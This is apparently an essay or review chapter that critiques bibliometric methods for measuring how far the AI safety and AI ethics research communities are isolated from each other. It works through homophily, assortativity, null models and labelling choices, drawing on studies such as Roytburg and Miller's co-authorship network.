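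With UMAP's default settings, Shrestha and colleagues got three clusters and an index of 0.36. When they had UMAP consider 30 neighbours of each paper instead of 15, and let it pack the points more tightly, they got four clusters and an index of 0.53. They take the default run as confirmation of their domains, because each of the four largest domains falls mostly into a single cluster, with overlaps of 81 to 90 per cent. I don't find this persuasive, because with only three clusters, at least two of those four domains must share one. If all 692 papers had fallen into one cluster, every domain would have had an overlap of 100 per cent and the index would have been 0.

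The 0.53 also overstates the match between the clusters and the domain labels. Shrestha and colleagues write that the clustering never used those labels, but their methods section says they chose UMAP's settings by how well the map separated the same domains. The 0.36 is therefore the more independent figure, and it indicates a weak match.

The hand labels aren't necessarily right either. The 38 papers on graph-based methods were scattered over all four clusters in the tuned version, and Shrestha and colleagues suggest this might be because several areas use these methods as a tool. But a researcher working from the clusters wouldn't notice the isolation of graph-based fairness, which the hand labels make it possible to study.

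### Which side a word belongs to

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers and wrote lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They tested the lists on 150 papers from surveys and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The keywords identified 90.67 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. These figures are probably too high for the literature as a whole, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

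The false positive rates were 41.3 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller don't say which papers these rates refer to, and neither obvious reading fits the rest of their data. If the rates refer to the unrelated NeurIPS papers, they seem too high, because only 13 per cent of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. If they refer to papers from the other community, a large share of the final corpus should have matched both lists, but only 9.5 per cent did. Either way, the lists matched many irrelevant papers, so Roytburg and Miller then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read each title and abstract and judge whether the main topic was safety or ethics.

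| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Passed the language-model filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 |
| SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) | 130 | 115 | 112 |

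In a check of 120 decisions, the model's decisions matched one human annotator's 91 per cent of the time and the other's 94 per cent. That agreement is good, but the filter kept 98 per cent of keyword matches from ICLR and only 53 per cent of those from NeurIPS, which is odd because the two conferences publish much the same kind of work. The model was also instructed to reject surveys and datasets without a new contribution to safety or ethics. One would expect surveys in particular to cite both communities, so a citation study that used this filter would exaggerate the communities' isolation.

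More importantly, the filter only decided which papers to keep, while the keywords decided which side each paper was on. A paper counted as purely safety if it matched safety terms and no ethics terms, and the reverse for ethics. The human checks of the filter therefore provide little evidence about whether those labels are right.

Some of the terms could have gone on either list. "Interpretability" and "explainability" count as safety, while "transparency" counts as ethics, except in the phrase "AI transparency", which is on the safety list. "Formal verification" is also a safety term, so the study can't show any gap between verification and safety. If all six invented papers used the word "explainability" and no ethics term, they would all count as safety papers, and the two citations between the communities would count as citations within safety. Assigning a shared topic to one side exaggerates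 the communities' overall isolation. The rule for pure papers does too, because an ethics author who reads safety work and picks up some of its vocabulary moves into the mixed category. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed, so the result depends heavily on how an analysis treats them.

Scattered labelling mistakes have the opposite effect, lowering measured homophily. If two communities never cite each other, homophily is 100 per cent. If a random 10 per cent of papers are then given the wrong label, a link looks internal only when both of its papers are labelled correctly or both incorrectly, so measured homophily falls to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. Mistakes on this scale are quite possible. In *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) labelled papers about getting answers from tables of data both by counting terms and by asking a language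 model, and the two methods agreed on 86.2 per cent of them. The researchers settled the rest by hand, which is practical for 181 papers but not for 6,442.

Another option is to give disputed topics their own class. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts 69,290 papers, does this for truthfulness, reliability and explainability because "Both fields claim this work". This seems more honest than assigning these topics to one side. But comparing only the safety and ethics classes then leaves out the work most likely to connect the two fields, and will exaggerate their isolation.

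### Missing references

Even a well-chosen set of papers is of little use if the database lacks their reference lists. Gomm and colleagues studied whether researchers on table question answering and two related tasks cite papers labelled with the other tasks. They compared three sources for the citations among their 181 papers. They found 959 links by extracting the reference lists from the PDFs and matching the titles, 809 in Semantic Scholar, and 109 in OpenAlex, a free database that many bibliometric studies rely on. They then added 40 links that the extraction had missed, for a final network of 999.

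The PDFs supplied 96 per cent of the links in that final network, Semantic Scholar 81 per cent and OpenAlex 11 per cent. With OpenAlex alone, the average paper would have had 0.6 references to others in the set instead of 5.5, and the field would have looked largely disconnected. Gomm and colleagues don't explain the gap. My guess is that OpenAlex lacks complete reference lists for many preprints and machine learning conference papers.

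If references go missing at random, the network has fewer links of every kind and homophily stays about the same, but a study that counts papers with no link to the other community will overstate isolation. The problem is more serious when only one community's reference lists are missing. Homophily among the six invented papers is 71 per cent, with five of the seven citations inside a community. If the database has no reference lists for the ethics papers, only the three citations made by safety papers remain, all to other safety papers, and homophily rises to 100 per cent. If it lacks the safety papers' lists instead, the four citations made by ethics papers remain, two of them to safety papers, and homophily falls to 50 per cent. A study that relies on a database should therefore report how many reference lists it has for each community and check a sample against the PDFs.

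Citations to papers outside the corpus are also lost. In the study by Gomm and colleagues, about a quarter of the papers on data analysis agents cite none of the other papers in the study. Gomm and colleagues point out that this is partly due to the scope of their review, since these papers may well cite work it didn't include. Leaving out that work makes the group look more isolated than it is. If a corpus leaves out a whole type of publication, such as the forum posts where much of the work on agent foundations appears, it can't measure the isolation of the community that publishes that way.

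### New limits on preprints

Studies that include preprints now have another problem. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, the main preprint repository in computer science, has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out a policy for authors who use AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that they rose again in October, the limit's first month, to a record 42,152. Without the limit the figure might have been higher, so later counts may understate how much people are writing.

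The limit won't affect all communities equally. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that it counts rejected submissions but not papers that a co-author submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit, which someone who writes alone can't do. Conceptual work with one or two authors will probably lose more preprints than laboratory work with twenty, so a fall in conceptual preprints after October 2026 would not by itself show a loss of interest.

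The effect on links is harder to predict. According to Gault (2026), arXiv's complaints included researchers splitting one study into several papers. Three such papers that cite each other add three links within a community even though no one has read anything new, so the surge in submissions probably made the communities look more isolated than they were. If the limit leads authors to combine their results, those links will disappear and homophily will fall, which an analyst could mistake for the communities growing closer.

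An earlier rule may matter more for studies of safety and ethics. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The safety researcher Stephen Casper, quoted by MEXC, objected that such papers come disproportionately from young people and people without much computing power, and worried about the effect on ethics and governance research. He raised this as a concern and did not present it as a measured effect. Authors are most likely to discuss both communities together in reviews and position papers, so delaying these papers removes links between the communities from recent preprint data and exaggerates isolation, most of all in the latest months. A study that follows the divide over time should therefore check whether any change around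 October 2025 or October 2026 also appears in conference papers, which these rules don't restrict.

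## How to tell isolation from chance and from ordinary specialisation

Suppose a study finds that 80 per cent of the links join members of the same community. Whether that is a lot depends on how big the communities are, how many links their members have, when their papers came out, and what the papers are about. Analysts have good corrections for size and number of links, and passable ones for dates. Correcting for subject matter is much harder, and it matters most for the claim that these communities ignore work they could use.

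### How many links fall within a community by chance

Homophily, the share of links that fall within communities, can be high even when people link at random. If 70 safety researchers and 30 ethics researchers choose their co-authors at random, the chance that both ends of a link are in safety is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that both are in ethics is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives a homophily of 58 per cent. With groups of 90 and 10, it is 82 per cent. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, list 16 measures of homophily and consider the share of links within communities unreliable for comparing networks with different group sizes.

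Head counts also give the wrong baseline if one group's members have more links than the other's, as *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) points out. Suppose the 70 safety researchers have six co-authors each and the 30 ethics researchers have two. Safety then has 420 of the 480 link ends, or 87.5 per cent, and random linking would put 0.875² + 0.125² = 78 per cent of links within groups, instead of 58 per cent. Such a difference in co-author numbers could easily arise, since papers from company laboratories often have long author lists.

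The usual way to correct for this is the assortativity coefficient, r, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines as

r = (observed homophily − expected homophily) / (1 − expected homophily)

where the expected homophily comes from the shares of link ends. An r of 0 means that links ignore the communities, and an r of 1 means that no link crosses between them. Some machine learning papers call the same quantity "adjusted homophily", according to *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024). If the researchers above had an observed homophily of 89 per cent, r would be (0.89 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.5. Someone who used head counts would have got (0.89 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.74.

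The top of the fraction is the modularity, Q, of the two communities. For the six invented papers on explaining AI models, Q is 0.20 and the expected homophily is 0.51, so r is 0.20 / 0.49, or about 0.42.

In Newman's examples, r was 0.62 for race in a 1992 study of sexual partnerships in San Francisco, and 0.59 for American college football. The football value is high because teams mostly play others in their own conference and the conferences follow geography, not because colleges in Ohio and California are avoiding each other.

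The bottom of the scale is less intuitive. If four communities have equal shares of the link ends, random linking joins different communities 75 per cent of the time. A network with no links within communities is therefore not very far from a random one, and its r is only −0.33.

### Why large communities look closed and small ones look open

The coefficient r is also distorted by the sizes of the communities. Suppose 1,000 researchers are split into two communities, where any two people in the same community have a 0.8 per cent chance of being co-authors and any two people in different communities have a 0.2 per cent chance. If the sizes of the communities change but these probabilities do not, r changes even though everyone behaves the same way.

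| | Communities of 500 and 500 | Communities of 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Links within communities | 1,996 | 3,276 |
| Links between communities | 500 | 180 |
| Homophily | 80% | 95% |
| Expected from link ends | 50% | 93% |
| Assortativity, r | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Within-community rate divided by cross-community rate | 4 | 4 |

When communities are unequal in size rather than equal, the network looks more divided if one reports homophily, and much less divided if one reports r. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, show that r shrinks towards zero as the smaller group gets smaller, even if nobody's behaviour changes. In collaborations between computer scientists from 1980 to 2010, they found that a version of r for gender corrected for group sizes stayed at around 0.15, while the uncorrected r rose to 0.10 as the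 share of women nearly doubled, from 11 to 21 per cent. That rise could be mistaken for growing separation between men and women. The same thing could happen in AI safety, where the workforce has grown quickly.

In the right-hand column, a member of the large community has on average 7.2 co-authors inside it and 0.2 outside, so 97 per cent of that community's links are internal. A member of the small community has 0.8 inside and 1.8 outside, so 31 per cent are internal. Both communities follow the same rule, and the percentages differ because the small one has fewer insiders to write with. An observer would probably still call the large community closed and the small one open.

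Its members also have fewer co-authors overall, 2.6 against 7.4. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) derives this as a general result: when people prefer their own kind, the smaller group gets less than its share of the links. The baseline for r takes each group's share of links as given, so r leaves out part of the effect of separation on a small community.

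Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found this effect of size in real data, though they don't describe it that way. In *From Insights to Actions*, they studied citations to interpretability research within natural language processing (NLP). Most came from outside the interpretability subfield, which they take as evidence of its wider influence, but interpretability did not stand out from other subfields in this respect. Any subfield that is a small part of a large literature will tend to get most of its citations from outside.

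The measure in the last row of the table is the only one that group size doesn't affect. It compares the chance of a link between two people in the same community with the chance of a link between two people in different ones. Saxena and colleagues describe a similar measure, the odds ratio, which is practically identical when links are rare, and list its independence from group sizes as an advantage. Its weakness is that people with no links can distort it, so the result depends on whether the analyst includes them.

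A single ratio can still hide differences between the two groups. Karimi and Oliveira show that r can be zero when a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority also strongly prefers the minority. Anyone studying whether two communities read each other should therefore report each community's rates separately.

### Measuring the distance between communities

Homophily measures only direct links. Two researchers who have never written a paper together may still share a co-author through whom ideas could travel. The shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest links, and reachability within k steps is the share of pairs whose shortest path has k links or fewer.

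The five authors in the first invented network form a chain: Ana and Ben (safety), Chen (both), Dara and Eli (ethics).

| Pair | Shortest path |
|---|---|
| Ben and Dara | 2 |
| Ben and Eli | 3 |
| Ana and Dara | 3 |
| Ana and Eli | 4 |

The average distance across the divide is 3, compared with 1 within each community. Three of the four pairs can reach each other within three steps, so reachability at k = 3 is 75 per cent.

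Average distance can mislead because it leaves out pairs with no path between them. If Ana and Ben had never written their paper, Ana would drop out of the network and the average distance would fall to 2.5, making the communities appear closer together. Reachability within three steps would also fall, to 50 per cent, correctly showing that they were less connected. Roytburg and Miller report both measures.

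They also measure how far the connections depend on a few people. They rank the authors, usually by number of co-authors, and calculate the share of shortest paths between the communities that pass through at least one author in, say, the top 1 per cent. In the chain, all four paths pass through Chen, one of the five authors.

A high share of the paths between two communities can run through a few people even when there is no divide. Suppose 20 researchers have each written with the same professor and with nobody else. Every path between any two of them runs through the professor, however one sorts the 20 into communities. Most scientific fields have some people like this professor. To show that links across a divide depend on a few brokers, an analyst needs to know how much the paths within each community also depend on a few people, or what the share would be if the communities were arbitrary.

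### Randomising the network

To compare a network with chance, an analyst uses a null model, randomising the network many times, recalculating the measure each time, and checking whether the real value is unusual. Hobson, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis*, prefer the term "reference model", because a good one is only partly random, keeping some features of the data and scrambling others.

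They illustrate the choice with burbils, an imaginary species with red or orange noses. One research team wants to know whether burbils associate by nose colour. It leaves the record of who associates with whom unchanged, shuffles the nose colours among the animals 9,999 times, and finds that burbils associate with their own colour more in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions. A second team wants to know whether burbils associate "at random". It generates random networks, finds no difference on the measure it chose, and can't say what it has learned. Asking whether safety and ethics researchers collaborate at random is like asking the second team's question.

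#### Shuffling the labels

The first burbil team used label shuffling, which keeps every link, and therefore every path, but reassigns the community labels at random. The six invented papers can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so we can check them all. The real split puts five of the seven citations within a community. Another split puts four there, and the other eight put between one and three. The average across all ten is 2.8, or 40 per cent. Only the real split reaches five, so p, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance, is 0.1. Most researchers would want 0.05 or less before ruling chance out, so six papers are too few to do that here. In a real network with thousands of papers, a program tries a thousand or more random shuffles instead of checking every split.

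Shuffling the labels does not correct for differences in activity. In the example of 70 safety researchers with six co-authors each and 30 ethics researchers with two, random linking gives a homophily of 78 per cent. Shuffling removes the link between a researcher's label and their number of co-authors, so the shuffled networks have a homophily of only about 58 per cent. The test would therefore give strong evidence of separation even though no researcher prefers co-authors from their own group.

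#### Rewiring the links

Degree-preserving rewiring deals with that problem by keeping each node's number of links (its degree) the same. The program picks two links at random, swaps their ends, and repeats this many times. For example, it might replace the links G–F and L–K with G–K and L–F. F, G, K and L each have as many links as before, but two links that were within communities now run between them. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) adds the condition that a swap must not link a node to itself or duplicate an existing link. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) traces the idea of such rewiring to 1891.

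Rewiring has a different weakness when the links are co-authorships. A paper with ten authors creates 45 links from one decision to work together. Rewiring moves each link separately, as if it came from its own decision, so it underestimates how much the results could vary by chance and produces a p-value that is too small. Shuffling the labels keeps the teams intact. Running both tests, as Roytburg and Miller did, is therefore sensible, and a finding that holds up in both deserves more trust.

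#### Labels that depend on the links

Neither test helps if the way an analyst assigns labels already rules out some links. Roytburg and Miller count an author as purely safety if none of that author's papers in the corpus matched an ethics term, and as purely ethics if none matched a safety term. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never be co-authors in their network, because a joint paper would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Any path between them must have at least two steps and run through someone with a mixed record, whatever the researchers' preferences.

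The shuffled networks don't have this restriction, because shuffling authors' labels can link a purely safety author to a purely ethics one. Some of the gap between the real and shuffled networks therefore comes from how the labels are defined. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels instead, then relabel each author from the new labels on their papers.

#### Keeping the dates in order

Citations need more careful treatment, since papers can only cite work that already exists. *Random acyclic networks* (Karrer, 2009) builds random networks in which every link points to an earlier node. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) instead swaps the cited papers of two randomly chosen citations, provided that no paper ends up citing one from a later year. Every paper keeps the same number of references and citations, but the dates of the citations it receives can change.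 A paper cited only in 2019 could end up with all its citations from 2026. The model in *Randomizing growing networks with a time-respecting null model* (2017) also preserves how each paper's links built up over time.

| Null model | What it keeps | What can still produce a false sign of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling | All links and paths; community sizes | One community's members have more links; specialisation |
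| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each member's label and number of links | Large teams; publication dates; specialisation |
| Swapping citations in date order | Each paper's references and citations; no citing of later work | Shifts over time in what people cite; specialisation |
| Time-respecting randomisation | The same, and how each paper's citations built up | Specialisation |

None of the four takes any account of what the papers are about.

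#### Significance and size

A low p-value also doesn't measure how large an effect is. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, tested whether researchers prefer co-authors of their own gender, using 252,413 papers from the journal archive JSTOR. The preference in molecular and cell biology was highly statistically significant but small. If every paper had two authors, choices that ignored gender would produce 39.8 mixed pairs per 100 papers, and the real figure was equivalent to 38.2. With enough papers, almost any preference will be statistically significant. Studies of AI communities have thousands of papers and tens of thousands of links, so a statistically significant separation is unsurprising and may still be small.

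### Counting only the citations that were possible

A simpler approach to citations needs no random networks. Gomm and colleagues list every pair of papers in which one could have cited the other, and calculate the share of pairs in which it did. They do this separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups, then divide the first rate by the second. In the papers they studied, which were about getting answers from tables of data, papers cited work on their own task at about six times the rate they cited work on a related one.

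Suppose that of the six invented papers, F and J appeared in the first year, G and K in the second, and H and L in the third. If a paper can cite only work from earlier years, there are 12 feasible pairs.

| | Feasible pairs | Citations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety citing safety | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Ethics citing ethics | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Safety citing ethics | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Ethics citing safety | 3 | 2 | 67% |

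The rate is 5 out of 6 within communities and 2 out of 6 across them, so the ratio is 2.5. The separate rows show that the ethics authors cite safety papers at the same rate as ethics papers, so the whole difference comes from the safety authors. Homophily for the same papers was 71 per cent, which does not reveal this asymmetry.

The sizes of the groups do not distort the ratio, and neither does one community having more recent papers that nobody has had time to cite. Gomm and colleagues go further and say that the method rules out both size and the age of the papers as explanations. They are right about size but only half right about age, because researchers prefer recent work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that citations in AI papers peak for work that is two years old.

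Differences in when two communities published can look like isolation. Suppose authors cite 10 per cent of all papers up to two years old and 2 per cent of older ones, regardless of community. One community published all its papers in 2018 and 2019, and the other in 2025 and 2026. Every feasible citation within a community is then to a recent paper, at a rate of 10 per cent, and every feasible citation across communities is to an older one, at 2 per cent. The ratio of the within-community rate to the cross-community rate is 5, although nobody prefers their own community. Real communities overlap in time, so the distortion would be smaller, but it could still arise because AI safety and AI ethics have grown at different speeds. Comparing only pairs of papers with the same gap in years corrects for it.

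Same-year papers are another difficulty. Gomm and colleagues count citations between them as feasible in both directions, which is reasonable in a field where preprints circulate for months before publication. But two papers can rarely cite each other, so about half of these pairs were never real opportunities for citation. In the invented example, all the same-year pairs are cross-community, so including them would double the cross-community pairs to 12 and raise the ratio from 2.5 to 5. Dating papers by month instead of year would avoid most of this problem.

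### How closed other research fields are

Studies of other fields give only a rough idea of whether a given figure is high for science in general, because they rarely use the same measures.

The best comparison is probably with natural language processing. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and the 3.1 million citations in them. The share of citations going to other NLP papers rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2020, and in 2022 it reached the average for 23 broad fields of study. Wahle and colleagues call this growing insularity and want researchers to respond to it. They acknowledge that NLP was a very small field in the 1980s, with little of its own work to cite, but reply that other fields have grown without the same change. The steep rise gives their reading some support, but the average level is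 also consistent with ordinary specialisation.

The same data show that citing one's own field more often than chance would predict is weak evidence of isolation. NLP papers make up about 0.04 per cent of the 209 million papers in the database. If researchers chose references at random from the whole database, about 0.04 per cent of the references in NLP papers would be to other NLP papers. The real share is about a thousand times higher, and the main reason is surely that people who study language processing find papers on it more useful than papers on unrelated subjects such as kidney disease.

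AI as a whole has also turned inward over a longer period. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracks the field's references from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, but by the time of the study, AI researchers cited mathematics and computer science most. Citations from the social sciences also failed to keep pace with AI's growing output. Frank and colleagues suggest that outsiders find conference papers and industry research hard to follow, and they found that social scientists were particularly unlikely to cite such work. The data end before today's language models, so they describe the field's history rather than its present. They do suggest that the distance between technical AI research and the study of its social effects is older than the current dispute between safety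 and ethics.

Gnewuch and Ruas provide a much smaller figure. They used 49,811 papers, mostly from ten leading AI conferences, to compare papers funded by large technology companies with papers that had other funding and papers that had none. The share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average of that share across the three groups. Their title refers to "greater insularity", but their results show that the other two groups favoured themselves by *more*, and their discussion calls the insularity moderate. A 2-point difference is a reasonable example of a real division that is too small to matter much.

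Draux, in *Fragmentation of AI research*, looked for silos in applied AI by mapping citations among 172 fields from 2014 to 2023. Artificial intelligence, machine learning and computational mathematics sat close together. Computational chemistry was far from AI and machine learning, each of which received less than 10 per cent of its citations, and Draux expects new methods to reach it more slowly. But 10 per cent is not obviously low, since each field would receive only 0.6 per cent if computational chemists spread their citations evenly over all 172. Machine learning could receive several times an even share of computational chemistry's citations and the two fields would still appear far apart on this map. Judging whether computational chemistry is isolated requires an expected share to compare with the actual one.

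### Why specialisation can look like isolation

A researcher who only cites work on their own topic will mostly cite their own community if that community dominates the topic. In an invented example, one topic has 90 safety papers and 10 ethics papers, and another has 10 safety papers and 90 ethics papers. Authors cite only papers on their own topic, chosen at random regardless of community. The chance that a citation stays within a community is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. The two communities are equal in size, so the figure expected by chance is 50 per cent and r is 0.64. Homophily is about as high as the 83.1 per cent that Roytburg and Miller found among co-authors in safety and ethics. With this many papers, a test against any null model in the table above would reject chance, even though specialisation by topic is the only cause.

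Wang and colleagues had the same problem with gender. Women are more common in some fields than in others, and people mostly write with colleagues in their own field, so co-authors will tend to share a gender even if nobody considers gender when choosing them. Wang and colleagues give an example of two small fields with values of −0.18 and −0.13 on a measure equivalent to r. In fields that small, chance alone would give −0.08 and −0.13, so men and women work together more than expected in the first field and about as much as expected in the second. Pooling the two fields raises the value to +0.45, only because one field has many more women than the other.

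Wang and colleagues divided JSTOR into 1,450 narrow fields and shuffled authors almost entirely within them, which kept each field's mix of men and women but scrambled who wrote with whom. The apparent preference for co-authors of one's own gender averaged 0.05 in the shuffled data, compared with 0.11 in the real data. The structure of the fields therefore accounted for nearly half of it. The rest may reflect a real preference, though Wang and colleagues note that other characteristics they did not observe could explain some of it.

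One could apply this method to AI research by sorting papers into narrow topics, shuffling the community labels within each topic, and comparing homophily in the real and shuffled data. In the example with two topics, the shuffled data would also average about 82 per cent, so topic would account for the apparent isolation.

The analogy with gender is imperfect because a paper's community, unlike a person's gender, is often defined by research topic. If an analyst counts every paper on reward hacking as safety and every paper on biased hiring software as ethics, most topics will contain only one community, and shuffling labels within them will change nothing. Only mixed topics provide evidence, but there may be few of them, and for the reasons given earlier, analysts tend to assign them to one side or leave them out.

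A more direct method is to compare pairs of papers that are about equally similar in subject. The two invented examples below each have 1,000 feasible pairs within communities and 1,000 across them.

| | Specialised world | Fragmented world |
|---|---|---|
| *Pairs within communities* | | |
| Similar pairs, citation rate | 600, at 10% | 600, at 10% |
| Dissimilar pairs, citation rate | 400, at 1% | 400, at 1% |
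| Citations | 64 | 64 |
| *Pairs across communities* | | |
| Similar pairs, citation rate | 100, at 10% | 600, at 2.5% |
| Dissimilar pairs, citation rate | 900, at 1% | 400, at 1% |
| Citations | 19 | 19 |
| **Ratio of rates** | **3.4** | **3.4** |

The totals are identical in both worlds, so homophily, r and the ratio over feasible pairs are too. In the specialised world, authors cite similar work equally often whichever community it comes from, but the other community produces little of it. Telling these researchers to read each other more would mostly waste their time. In the fragmented world, the communities' work overlaps a great deal, but authors are only a quarter as likely to cite a similar paper if it comes from the other community, so the same advice might help.

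A high ratio can't distinguish isolation from ordinary specialisation, however extreme it is. If the ratio were 20 instead of 3.4, the communities might be more hostile, or they might have even less in common. The citation rate among similar pairs can distinguish the two explanations, but an analyst can calculate it only after deciding which pairs are similar.

A program that judges similarity by wording will class two papers as dissimilar if they address the same problem in different vocabularies, which makes fragmentation look like specialisation. A gap that remains among pairs with similar wording is therefore fairly good evidence of fragmentation. The absence of a gap is weak evidence against it unless people who know both literatures have also judged which papers address the same problem.

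## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of the collaborations in their network of safety and ethics researchers were within a single community. This is the most direct evidence so far that the two communities work separately, and other researchers have started to build on it. The separation is probably real, but the figure overstates it because of how the study labels authors. Some of its other results, about brokers and distances, are close to what random labels would produce.

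### Who is in the network

The study covers papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four in machine learning and general AI, five in natural language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. The keyword and language-model filters cut 102,329 papers to 6,442, by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in the author network, because it would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

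| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The "ethics" side of this network is broader than the community that meets at FAccT and AIES. Those two conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Even if all of them were pure ethics papers, the other ten conferences supplied 1,610 of the 2,959 pure ethics papers, or 54 per cent. Many people on the ethics side may therefore be engineers who work on biased or abusive language and have never been to FAccT.

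The last row of the table is surprising in a study that describes the field as deeply insular: 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers have work labelled on both sides. If a paper's label had nothing to do with who wrote it, 59 per cent of authors with two papers and 81 per cent of those with three would be mixed in this way, so authors do stick to one side more than chance would predict. Given the high error rates of the word lists, some authors will be counted as mixed only because a keyword mislabelled a paper.

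The study also pools all six years into one network, so someone who worked on biased word lists in 2020 and on jailbreaks in 2024 counts as mixed, just like someone who works on both at once. The number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but the pooled network can't show whether the communities became closer or more separate as they grew.

### How 83.1 per cent compares with chance

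The overall homophily of 83.1 per cent is higher than the figure for either safety (73.5 per cent) or ethics (68.2 per cent). Each community's figure covers only links that involve its own authors, so a link between the communities counts against both figures, but it counts only once in the overall total.

The three percentages determine the relative numbers of links. If there are 100 links between the communities, there must be 277 within safety, because 73.5 per cent of the links involving safety authors are internal. By the same reasoning, there are 214 within ethics. The overall homophily is then (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 per cent, which matches the published figure.

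Roytburg and Miller don't report what share of links would fall within communities by chance, but it can be calculated from these counts. Safety has 2 × 277 + 100 = 654 link ends and ethics has 2 × 214 + 100 = 528, or about 55 and 45 per cent of the total. If links were random, 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51 per cent, would fall within communities. The observed share is 0.83, so the assortativity coefficient r is (0.83 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 0.66.

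The study's second network links papers that share an author, and the same arithmetic applies to it.

| | Author network | Expected by chance | Paper network | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links that stay within a community | 83.1% | 51% | 71.2% | 52% |
| Links involving safety that stay in safety | 73.5% | 38% | 46.5% | 25% |
| Links involving ethics that stay in ethics | 68.2% | 29% | 61.6% | 43% |
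| Assortativity, r | 0.66 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The "expected" columns and the values of r are derived from the published percentages and do not appear in the study. They matter most for the safety papers, whose homophily of 46.5 per cent is nearly twice what chance would produce, although the percentage alone could suggest a community that mostly co-authors with outsiders.

If S and E are the numbers of links within the two communities and C is the number between them, then 2√(S × E) / C is the ratio of the typical rate of linking within a community (the geometric mean of the two internal rates) to the rate between communities. The community sizes cancel out, so the ratio can be calculated without them. It is about 4.9 for authors and 2.4 for papers. Two researchers in the same community are therefore roughly five times as likely to have written together as two in different communities.

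That substantial gap easily passed both of the study's significance tests, but ordinary specialisation could produce one about as large. In the invented example of two topics, each dominated by one community, r was 0.64 even though authors chose co-authors without regard to community. Roytburg and Miller did not compare authors who work on the same topic or attend the same conferences, so their data can't distinguish specialisation from division between the communities.

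### What happened to the mixed authors

The study's definitions rule out joint papers between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author. If the network's "safety" and "ethics" authors were all pure, there would be no links between the two groups and homophily would be 100 per cent. Homophily is 83.1 per cent, so at least one group must include mixed authors.

The study also can't have treated them as a third group. It recalculates homophily after removing up to 400 of the best-connected nodes, which gives ten sets of three percentages across the two networks. All ten fit a count with only two groups, to within rounding. A third group with many internal links could push the overall figure above both of the others, but it would be very unlikely to match a two-group count in all ten sets by accident.

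Most likely, an author with more safety matches than ethics matches counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller don't state the rule in the published version, but the code and data they link to should show what it is. Their description of the result can't be right. They write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That would require the 49 per cent of authors with matches in only one field to account for at least 83 per cent of the ends of co-authorship links. Mixed authors tend to have more papers, so they probably have more than their share of co-authors.

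The headline figure of 83.1 per cent depends heavily on the rule for handling mixed authors. Dropping them would raise it to 100 per cent. Counting every link to a mixed author as a link outside the community would make it much lower, perhaps below half. A majority rule is a sensible compromise, but it groups someone who splits their time 60–40 with someone who has never written about the other subject. It would be better to report homophily under all three rules, or to show how likely two authors are to collaborate at each distance between their scores.

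### Why co-authors tend to get the same label

An author's label comes from their papers, and co-authors share at least one, so part of the evidence for one co-author's label is also evidence for the other's. No rule for mixed authors would remove this further difficulty.

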